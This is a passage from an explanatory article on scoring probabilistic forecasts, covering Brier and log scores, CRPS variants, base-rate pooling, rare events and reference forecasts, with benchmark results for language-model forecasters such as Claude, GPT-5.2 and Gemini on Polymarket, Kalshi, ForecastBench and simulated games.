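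Real-world evidence supports the narrower claim that models' ranges are too tight. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numeric questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The best model's intervals, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's did so 61.5% of the time. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company. A yes/no benchmark could not have measured this, because a single probability does not show how wide a model's range is.

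The reversal within the May study holds however the conflict is resolved, because the study applies two proper scores to identical forecasts. The more capable models tended to do better on one score and worse on the other.

### More thresholds

The smallest change is to ask about several thresholds instead of one. The protest question could cover a 50% fall, no change, and rises of 10%, 50% and 400%. The average of the five Brier scores is a form of the RPS, so it still depends on which thresholds are chosen.

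Scoring at several thresholds can still miss the problem. The May study recommends either a score that covers the whole tail or Brier scores at a range of high thresholds. Its measles test shows that the second option works only if some thresholds lie well above past outcomes, since the more capable models scored better at all nine thresholds it tried. An organiser who takes thresholds from the historical record, as climate forecasters do for terciles, would have to add some higher than any value in that record.

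### The CRPS from percentiles

An organiser who asks for percentiles doesn't have to choose thresholds, because the forecaster supplies the values. The average pinball loss over five percentiles is a rough approximation of the CRPS, and a sixth percentile at the 95th or 99th would cover more of the tail. The organiser still has to decide how to combine scores from questions with different units.

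Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the forecasts and the outcomes before calculating an interval score. The score stays proper, and a forecast of half the true value is penalized the same for 20 deaths as for 20,000. The method does not work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as monthly changes in employment, and it reduces the penalty for the kind of overshoot that drove the May result. When 200 cases occur, a 90th percentile of 100,000 is about a thousand times as far off as one of 100 on the original scale, but only about nine times as far off on a log scale. Dividing by a scale fixed in advance for each series, as Lee and colleagues do, keeps the penalty for overshoot large.

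When a score heavily penalises large errors, a few faulty replies can distort the average. When Lee and colleagues compared prompts for the city-building game, three faulty replies out of 10,800, some of them in the wrong units, raised one prompt's average score from 0.065 to 216. They then introduced a rule that discards answers with an implausible median. Such a rule can reward a model for giving an absurd answer, which is discarded, over a bad one, which is penalised. An organiser could instead publish the rule beforehand and replace rejected answers with a reference forecast.

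### Threshold-weighted CRPS

Sometimes readers care mainly about one end of the range, such as admissions above a hospital's capacity. It is tempting to score only the weeks when admissions passed that level, but that rewards forecasters who always predict a crisis. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed in 2011, scores every week and restricts the range of thresholds instead. For readers who care about values above $t$, it is

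$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx .$$

The threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only the range above $t$ equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing every value below $t$, in both the forecast and the outcome, with $t$ itself. The same replacement works for percentile forecasts. Suppose a hospital can handle 150 admissions and a model's five percentiles are 60, 80, 100, 130 and 180. They become 150, 150, 150, 150 and 180. If 110 people arrive, the outcome also becomes 150, and the pinball losses add up to 3, a small penalty for a 90th percentile above 150. If 240 people arrive, the losses add up to 198.

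The excess score above 120 admissions is 0.73 for forecaster G and 0.21 for forecaster H. This gap is much wider than on the full CRPS because most of H's error lies below 120. The score is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster can report anything about values below the threshold $t$ without changing the score. For this reason, *Beyond the record* (2026), which uses the score to test AI weather models on record-breaking extremes, also reports the ordinary CRPS. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports both scores too, along with the Brier score for whether the threshold was passed.

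Organisers who collect percentiles can also weight the tail by probability level. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) averages pinball losses over high percentiles only. This method doesn't need a threshold set as a number of people, so it suits countries of very different sizes. The paper also reports the loss at the 95th percentile alone, for governments that plan reception capacity around that level.

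ForecastBench would be the obvious place to use these scores. The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled the benchmark's quantile questions for fall 2026 but does not appear to have launched them by early December. The quantile format would suit its dataset questions, because the software has the full series of numbers behind each Yes or No. Market questions are harder to convert because the exchange or forecasting site has written the threshold into the question.

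## Question sets dominated by base rates

The threshold an organiser chooses determines how often the answer will be No. Protests in Niger may rise by 10% fairly often but will almost never rise by 400%. The base rate of No answers has a large effect on the Brier score.

If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time, without reading the questions, gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, or 78% on the Brier Index. On a set of coin flips, the best possible forecast scores 0.25, or 50% on the index. The first forecaster looks far better, but neither knows anything about individual questions. A constant forecast at the base rate $r$ scores $r(1-r)$, which falls from 0.24 when 40% of answers are Yes to 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 10%.

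Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. Tornadoes are so rare that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right about 98% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (1996), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, describes the episode.

### Murphy's decomposition

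In 1973, Murphy published a way to separate what the forecaster contributes to a Brier score from what the questions contribute. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, and a share $\bar o_k$ of those events happened. With $N$ forecasts and an overall base rate $\bar o$,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}} .$$

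Lower calibration error is better, as is higher discrimination, which is higher when the groups' frequencies are further from the base rate. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the score of a constant forecast at the base rate.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions using only two probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Calibration error | Discrimination |
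|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 8 (10%) | 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.008 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.032 |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Outcome uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160, so the Brier score is 0.010 − 0.040 + 0.160 = 0.130. The forecaster who gives 5% on every question in the other set has zero discrimination but gets a much better score, 0.0475. The skill score against the base rate is discrimination minus calibration error, divided by outcome uncertainty, which here is (0.040 − 0.010) / 0.160 ≈ 0.19.

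*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) makes the terms easier to interpret by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed for it. Here, 5% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 60%. The corrected forecasts score 0.120, which is 0.010 better than the original forecasts and 0.040 better than a constant forecast of 20%. The first difference is the calibration error, and the second is discrimination. The same subtractions work for the log score and the CRPS.

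Calibration error alone can't measure forecasting skill on a question set where most answers are No. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that asks, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% has perfect calibration. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is more useful but has worse calibration, since one of the five front-runners won, a rate of 20% rather than 10%. The full decomposition of the Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher, because the gain in discrimination (0.0019) outweighs the calibration error (0.0005).

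### The pooling error

Murphy's formula calculates outcome uncertainty from a single overall rate, which can inflate skill scores when a set mixes questions with different base rates. If half the events in a set happen 5% of the time and the other half happen 50% of the time, the pooled rate is 27.5%, and a reference forecast of that rate scores 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.199. A forecaster who knows only the two group rates answers 5% or 50% and scores (0.0475 + 0.25)/2 = 0.149. The skill score is 1 − 0.149/0.199 = 0.25, even though the forecaster can't distinguish between questions within either group.

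*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows this problem in weather verification with an imaginary planet that has two small islands. Weather forecasting is impossible there, so forecasters can only quote their own island's climate when they give the probability that the temperature will be above zero. If the islands have the same climate, the skill score is zero, as it should be. As one island gets warmer and the other colder by the same amount, the score rises, because the reference forecast, pooled across both islands, stays at 50% while each island's weather becomes more predictable. If the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on one island and one below on the other, the forecasters get a skill score of about 0.47.

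Rewording questions can have the same effect. Suppose every event in a set has a 5% chance, and the organiser rewrites half the questions to ask whether the event will not happen. A consistent forecaster now answers 5% to half of the questions and 95% to the others, and still scores 0.0475. But the pooled base rate is now 50%, so the reference scores 0.25 and the forecaster's skill score rises from 0 to 0.81.

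The remedy is to calculate the reference separately for each group and then combine the groups. In the mixed set above, the reference becomes 5% for the first group and 50% for the second, and the skill score falls to zero. Hamill and Juras tested this on 25 winters of daily forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall at places across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and is meant to be 0 for random ones. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. Sorting places into six groups by how often it rained that much, then averaging the groups' scores, gave about 0.28.

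An organiser can combine groups by dividing the total error across all groups by the reference's total error, or by averaging the groups' skill scores. The two methods can give different results. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about 5% events and 50 coin flips. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15.

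| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill, errors added first | Skill, average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Adding up the errors across groups before computing the score favours the second forecaster because the coin flips contribute most of the error. Hamill and Juras prefer averaging the group scores when the aim is to weight each group equally, but they warn that outliers can distort the average. Fifty questions about 5% events will produce about two or three Yes answers, so half of the averaged score would depend on those few events. Reporting each group's score separately avoids having to choose between the two methods.

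The groups' base rates should come from earlier data, because rates taken from the questions being scored make the reference forecast look better than it was, especially in small groups. Hamill and Juras also suggest choosing an event that is equally common in every group, such as a value falling in the group's top tercile. With any method, they recommend first scoring the climatological forecast to check that it gets zero skill.

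### Language models against base rates

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared models with a base rate on 3,000 settled yes/no Polymarket questions in nine domains. The models saw only the question's wording and could not search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the base rate scored 0.216, which implies that one answer, presumably No, was right about 68% of the time.

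| Model | Brier score | Skill against a constant 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

About half of Claude's apparent skill against a coin flip disappears. Qwen 32B's remaining edge is indistinguishable from zero. (Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, so it may have seen some of the answers, but its score suggests that this didn't help much.)

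Li and colleagues also published Murphy's decomposition for Opus, separately for the earlier and later questions.

| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus's discrimination was almost a third lower on new events than on events it could have read about in training. Its Brier score was still better on the new events because its calibration was better and those questions had more lopsided outcomes.

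Models that can search seem to discriminate better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions, of which 29% resolved Yes, and gave models the results of web research. Discrimination ranged from 0.054 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.085 for Gemini 3 Pro, or 26% to 41% of the outcome uncertainty. The figure for Opus on the later Polymarket questions was 16%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and the research took place about a week after the earliest possible resolution date.

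These models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, well above the set's base rate of 29%. A gap that large adds at least 0.006 to 0.016 to the calibration error, which ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, so a uniform tilt towards Yes explains a good part of the error.

#### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange, 40% of which resolved Yes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a skill score of 0.057. Nel concluded that the other four did worse than uninformed guessing and that extended reasoning harms calibration.

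The benchmark's counts suggest another explanation. Nel asked each model for a Yes or No answer, then for its confidence that the answer was Yes.

| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities of Yes below 50% | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | −0.407 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | −0.799 |

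GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer, so a confident No was scored as a near-certain Yes. Claude is the only model whose number of No answers roughly matches its number of probabilities below 50%, and the only one with positive skill. The negative scores are therefore weak evidence about forecasting, and the conclusion about reasoning is also weakly supported.

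Claude's small positive score is also measured against a single rate pooled across categories with different base rates. In categories with at least 20 questions, the share of Yes answers ranged from 21% for elections to 60% for companies. A reference that gave each category its own rate would score 0.224, slightly better than Claude's 0.227. That reference has an unfair advantage because its rates come from the same 300 questions it is scored on, and three categories have four questions or fewer. With 13 categories, chance alone would produce about 0.010 of its 0.016 improvement over the pooled rate. After subtracting that, Claude's skill relative to the category rates is about 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero on 300 questions.

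Li and colleagues also used one pooled rate for all their domains. If base rates vary as much across Polymarket's domains as across Kalshi's categories, domain rates would explain about 0.006 of Claude's improvement of 0.024 to 0.033. Rates for narrower groups could explain more. If the markets were split evenly between two kinds, one resolving Yes 15% of the time and the other 48%, a forecaster who knew only those two rates would score 0.189, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

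#### ForecastBench

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested a reference forecast that uses no language model on ForecastBench questions from late 2025. For dataset questions, it looks up the base rate for the data source and question type. It scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, against 62.7 for Murphy's own forecasting agent and 59.6 for the entry from Cassi AI, which was then among the leaders. When these scores are converted back to Brier scores, the agent's skill is 0.44 relative to a constant 50% forecast and 0.20 relative to the reference forecast. Cassi's lead over the reference forecast was not statistically significant.

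ForecastBench's market questions are lopsided in a different way. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that about half of them have a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Some of these are near-certain Yes answers, so the overall base rate doesn't reveal the problem. If the prices are about right, a forecaster who copies them can expect a Brier score below 0.05 on that half of the set. Better judgment can hardly lower that score, so these questions improve everyone's average and do little to separate forecasters who have seen the price.

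### Whether knowing base rates is a skill

Someone could object that none of this is a flaw, because knowing how often things happen is a large part of forecasting. A forecaster who gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time and 50% to coin flips is more useful than one who can't tell them apart, and a score should reflect that.

There is good evidence that knowing base rates isn't trivial. In the Freeciv games of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues calculated base rates from similar questions about other games. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, none of the 24 models beat those rates, which had an excess Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best model. The models had read a report on one game and had not seen the others, so the base rates contained information they lacked. In the city-building game, 17 of the 24 models did beat the base rates.

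Meteorologists define skill more narrowly. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes it as the increase in accuracy that comes purely from the "smarts" of the forecast system. That definition suits a field where anyone can look up the local climate. Siegert's more general criterion is that the reference should be the forecast people would use if the forecaster were unavailable. By that criterion, a forecast that repeats the rainfall tables a farmer already has adds nothing, but a model that supplies a good base rate for protests in Niger helps someone who probably has no such table.

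The objection is weaker when the base rate belongs to the question set instead of the world. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions on whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve No. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing that about 70% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve No, which partly reflects which questions people choose to write. A model could learn that kind of base rate in training. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 27% of training questions resolved Yes, nearly the same share as among the test questions. Training with the Brier score cut the average gap between stated probabilities and outcomes from 0.110 to 0.057. But given one event that happened and one that didn't, the model's chance of assigning the higher probability to the first rose only from 72% to 75%. Some of the gain may therefore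 come from learning how often such questions resolve Yes, though we can't tell how much from the published figures.

Organisers can test whether a model has learned to lean towards No by reversing the wording of a random half of the questions. A model that knows about the events will change a 5% forecast to 95%, while one that leans towards No will lose its advantage.

The organiser can then report base-rate knowledge and finer judgment separately. On the mixed set of 5% and 50% events, the pooled rate scores 0.199 and the two group rates score 0.149. A model that scores 0.120 has a total skill of 0.40 against the pooled rate. Knowledge of the group rates would account for 0.25 of that, and the remaining 0.15 is improvement beyond them. To check whether the model's forecasts reflect the group rates, the organiser can replace each forecast with the model's average forecast for that group and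 score those averages. If they score close to 0.149, the forecasts do reflect the group rates, and any improvement of the original forecasts over the averages comes from distinguishing between questions of the same kind.

The split depends on how finely the organiser divides the questions. "Protests in Niger" is a narrower group than "conflict", and the narrower the group, the more of a forecaster's knowledge the reference already includes. Organisers should therefore fix the groups and publish their rates before anyone forecasts, using categories that an ordinary reader could look up.

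## Rare events

Some of the questions people most want answered are about events with base rates near zero, such as a new pandemic starting this year or a large bank failing. Almost every sensible forecast of such an event is a small probability, so a score has to separate forecasters by differences of a few percentage points or less. The Brier and log scores weigh errors in small probabilities very differently, so they can rank two forecasters in opposite orders.

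### Two wrong forecasts of a 1% event

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 5% and another says 0.01%. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the excess Brier score is $(f-p)^2$. The excess log score, using base-2 logarithms so that the unit is the bit, is

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score | Excess log score with a 0.1% floor |
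|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 bits | 0.036 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.052 bits | 0.020 bits |

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 0.01%. The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points, which is four for the first forecaster and about one for the second, so the second does better on average. The log score depends mostly on the ratio, and the second forecast is a hundred times too low, so the first does better. On average, a forecast of 0.01% scores about the same as 2% under the Brier score and about the same as 6.3% under the log score.

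The Brier score therefore barely penalises a forecaster who dismisses rare events. Compared with forecasting the true probabilities, answering 0% to a hundred 1% events adds the same total expected penalty as answering 60% to a single coin flip. Paleka and colleagues warn that Brier scores over-emphasise questions with high base rates for this reason. The log score only lightly penalises forecasts that are a few times too high, but its penalty for forecasts that are too low has no upper limit.

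Luck also affects the two scores differently. On a hundred independent events that each have a 1% chance of happening, the 5% forecaster gets the better log score if at least one happens, which has a 63% chance. The 0.01% forecaster gets the better Brier score if at most two happen, which has a 92% chance.

The last column of the table shows the effect of clipping at 0.1%, the floor that both Metaculus and ForecastBench-Sim use. The scoring software then treats the 0.01% forecast as 0.1%, and the ranking reverses. In this example, any floor above about 0.03% reverses the ranking. Clipping leaves the log score proper, but every forecast below the floor gets the same score. An organiser who asks about one-in-ten-thousand events needs a floor well below 0.01%, and should publish it.

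### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge disaster forecasts after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case to introduce a general problem. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to predict a disaster every time.

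Suppose a river town has 1,000 days of flood forecasts. A careful forecaster gives a 20% chance of flooding on 100 of those days, and it floods on 20 of them. The same forecaster gives a 1% chance on the other 900 days, and it floods on 9 of them. An alarmist gives a 90% chance every day.

| Days scored | Careful forecaster's Brier score | Alarmist's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 days | 0.025 | 0.787 |
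| The 29 flood days | 0.746 | 0.010 |

The careful forecaster's probabilities were exactly right, but on the flood days the alarmist looks almost perfect.

Numeric forecasts have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and noise. The noise made up two thirds of the variance. One forecaster knows the signal and gives the ideal forecast. A second knows only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", knows the signal but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

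| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The CRPS stops being proper once the organiser drops cases according to their outcome. When only outcomes above a threshold count, forecasters score best by deleting everything below the threshold from their distribution and scaling up the rest. The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column ranks the forecasts correctly, but it scores the ideal forecast only slightly better than the long-run distribution. Weighting the tail doesn't make up for having few extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues also found that, for extreme thresholds, a test based on the ordinary log score identified the true distribution better than tests based on tail-weighted scores.

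The dilemma weakens when events are highly predictable. In the same simulation with much less noise, the ideal forecaster scored best even when evaluated only on the extreme outcomes.

Organisers can safely group cases by what forecasters said. It flooded on 20% of the days when the careful forecaster said 20%, but on only 2.9% of the days when the alarmist said 90%. Organisers can still select cases by outcome unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions generated afterwards from news reports over-represent things that happened, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. A model that leans towards Yes would look better on such a set than it is.

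### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

In the real world, an organiser sees one outcome per question and never learns whether a 1% forecast was right. Lee and colleagues avoided this in ForecastBench-Sim by asking about simulated worlds that they could rerun. Their main test of rare events uses Micropolis, the open-source release of the original *SimCity*. They ran 15 of the game's built-in cities without a player, with random disasters switched on, and paused each at game years 20 and 30.

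For each paused city, the models read a report giving its current state, a history of six measures such as population, and a log of past disasters. They then answered 25 yes/no questions at each of four horizons, for a total of 3,000 across all cities. To find the true probabilities, the researchers restarted each paused city 1,000 times with different random numbers and counted how often each event happened.

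The researchers classed 940 questions as rare because the event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. Another 983 were mid-range, between 5% and 95%. They left out the 826 questions whose event never happened, since 1,000 replays can't distinguish an impossible event from one with a 0.1% chance. They chose the rare questions by probability, before drawing the outcomes, so a forecaster who exaggerates risks gains no advantage. They scored the rare questions in excess bits because the excess Brier score can't exceed 0.0025 for any forecast between 0% and 5%.

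They also ran eight games of Freeciv, each with five civilisations controlled by the game's own software, and replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60.

| | Micropolis | Freeciv |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare questions** | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Excess bits: best model | 0.048 | 0.151 |
| Excess bits: constant 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
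| Excess bits: base rate | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Correlation of accuracy with capability | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| **Mid-range questions** | 983 | 750 |
| Models that beat a constant 50% | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Correlation of accuracy with capability | 0.80 | 0.18 |

All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in both games, and none beat a forecaster who always says 5%. In Micropolis, the more capable models overestimated less.

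The constant 5% forecast is a harsh comparison because it uses the fact that every event in the set has a chance of 5% or less. The models' prompts didn't include that fact, and they mixed rare questions with common ones. The base rate, taken from the same questions in the other cities or games, is fairer because it doesn't use that fact.

In Freeciv, the models' problem was wider than rare events. Their average forecast was 26% for events with about a 9% chance and 38% for events with about a 91% chance. Forecasts that flat are bound to be too high for rare events and too low for likely ones. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities on the mid-range questions was 0.19 overall and 0.27 for the best model, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. (The constant 50% forecast also had an advantage there, since Lee and colleagues had spread the true probabilities evenly around 50%.)

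Models that gave low probabilities to everything therefore did well on Freeciv's rare questions and badly on its mid-range ones. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on the rare questions and 22nd on the mid-range ones, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd. Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on the rare questions and first on the mid-range ones. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.70, so the mix of questions would largely determine the winner of a combined Freeciv leaderboard. In Micropolis the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.76.

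#### How much of the overestimate is error

Lee and colleagues caution that the replays start from the simulator's complete state, while the models receive only a written report of it. Some of the excess score may be unavoidable for anyone who has only the report.

This gap matters most on the rare questions, because the researchers selected them by their true probability. Selecting them this way avoids the forecaster's dilemma but introduces a milder bias. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but hidden details give one a 1% chance of a disaster and the other 19%. The right forecast from the report is 10% for both. Only the first city's question goes into the rare set, so a forecaster who made perfect use of the report would seem to overestimate tenfold. The bias also affects the base rates, which use no language model and averaged 17% on Freeciv's rare questions, where the true probability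 averaged 2%.

The study can't determine how much of the models' overestimate comes from this bias. In its epidemic simulator, a standard epidemic formula that used only numbers printed in the report forecast new infections better than 17 of the 24 models, which suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the models' errors. An organiser could avoid the bias by selecting questions by something the forecaster can see, such as question type, and then scoring every question of that type.

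The size of the overestimate also depends on how many questions each prompt contains. In a test with eight models on five cities, the average excess on rare questions was 0.241 bits with one question per prompt, 0.137 with four and 0.100 with fifty. Mid-range scores changed much less. Copying from the sample answer seems to explain only part of the single-question error. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65%, one of the numbers in the sample answer, to about a quarter of the single-question prompts. With every forecast of 65% left out, the average excess was still 0.208 bits.

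The researchers also asked for the lowest reasoning setting each model offered. When they raised it for seven models on 200 mid-range Freeciv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant 50%. They didn't report the same check for rare events.

It is unclear whether skill in these worlds carries over to real forecasting. The models' combined ranking correlates at 0.90 with Metaculus's model leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena's, but only at 0.37 with ForecastBench's. After the researchers controlled for general capability, none of the three correlations was distinguishable from zero.

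### Why hit rates fade

Many warnings, such as flood alerts, are yes-or-no forecasts, and meteorologists score them by counting hits, misses and false alarms. Hits are events that followed a warning, misses are events without one, and false alarms are warnings without an event. The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that had one. In 1884, G. K. Gilbert criticised Finley's tornado statistics and proposed what meteorologists now call the threat score. It divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, so it leaves out days with neither a warning nor an event.

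The hit rate and the threat score shrink as events get rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) explain why in *The extreme dependency score*. If someone warns at random, as often as the event occurs, the hit rate equals the base rate and falls to zero with it. A skilful forecaster's hit rate falls more slowly, but it typically still falls. A reader who sees only these scores may wrongly conclude that nobody can forecast extremes.

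Stephenson and colleagues studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. Their results imply that, for heavy rain, the hit rate falls roughly in proportion to the fifth root of the base rate. The table applies that rule to an idealised forecaster who issues as many warnings as there are events.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Threat score | Share of all forecasts correct | Extremal dependence index |
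|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 92.6% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 98.8% | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 99.9% | 0.68 |

The last column is a measure from Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*. With hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, it is

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}.$$

Random warnings score 0, because then $H = F$, and perfect warnings score 1. The index depends on how fast $H$ and $F$ shrink relative to each other as events become rarer, so it doesn't shrink toward 0 with them. When events are very rare, $F$ is close to the base rate $p$ and $H$ is close to $p^{0.2}$, so the index approaches $(1-0.2)/(1+0.2)$, or 0.67, however small $p$ becomes.

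The index also doesn't change merely because events become more common. Ferro and Stephenson give the example of a system with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the base rate rises from 10% to 30% and those two rates stay the same, the threat score rises from 0.38 to 0.49, and the extreme dependency score that Stephenson's group had proposed in 2008 falls from 0.59 to 0.34. The new index stays at 0.67.

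A symmetric version, SEDI, adds matching terms for $1-F$ and $1-H$, so the score is the same whether the event is defined as rain or as no rain. According to an ECMWF report, researchers have used it to check rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Britain's Met Office. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), which presents an AI model for extreme rain and wind, also uses SEDI because threat scores tend towards zero for extreme events.

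These measures require yes-or-no forecasts, so a benchmark that collects probabilities would have to choose the probability at which a forecast counts as a warning. Scoring the probabilities directly in excess bits, or with the log score when the true chances are unknown, keeps more information. The index suits systems that issue alerts, but readers also need the hit rate, because in the bottom row of the table the index has hardly changed even though three quarters of the disasters arrive without a warning.

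## The reference forecast and the adjustment for question difficulty

The zero point of every measure of skill is set by the reference forecast the organiser chose, so the same forecasts can look expert or useless depending on the reference.

### From a coin flip to a human panel

The easiest reference forecast to beat spreads probability evenly over the possible answers, which means 50% on a yes/no question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), about an earlier forecasting competition, calls this forecast the uninformed judge and treats beating it as a minimum standard. Metaculus measures its Baseline score against the same forecast and tells users that many of their scores will be solidly positive, even on difficult questions, because that forecast is easy to beat.

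A base rate is usually harder to beat than a coin flip, and persistence, the forecast that the present state will continue, is sometimes harder still. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 was whether Wikipedia would still list Summer McIntosh as the world record holder in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Swimming records rarely fall in any given month, so a persistence forecast would be near 100%. If she keeps the record, a model that answered 97% has a skill score of 0.996 against a coin flip but −1.25 against a persistence forecast of 98%.

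A market price is a tougher reference because it reflects the research of everyone who trades on it. Kevin Murphy compared several systems with the price on 200 market questions that ForecastBench used in autumn 2025. The table converts his results to skill scores. Grok and Foresight each answered only half of the questions, so for them the last column uses the price's score on that half.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Skill against a constant 50% | Skill against the price |
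|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent | 83.8 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Cassi AI | 82.0 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| The price alone | 81.5 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Foresight-32B | 81.0 | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | 0.83 | −0.21 |

All four systems saw the price and look excellent compared with a coin flip, but two of them produced forecasts that were less accurate than the price itself. Even Murphy's agent, which scored better than the price, did not do so by a statistically significant margin, and it had the advantage of forecasting retrospectively, with filters to keep later news out of its searches.

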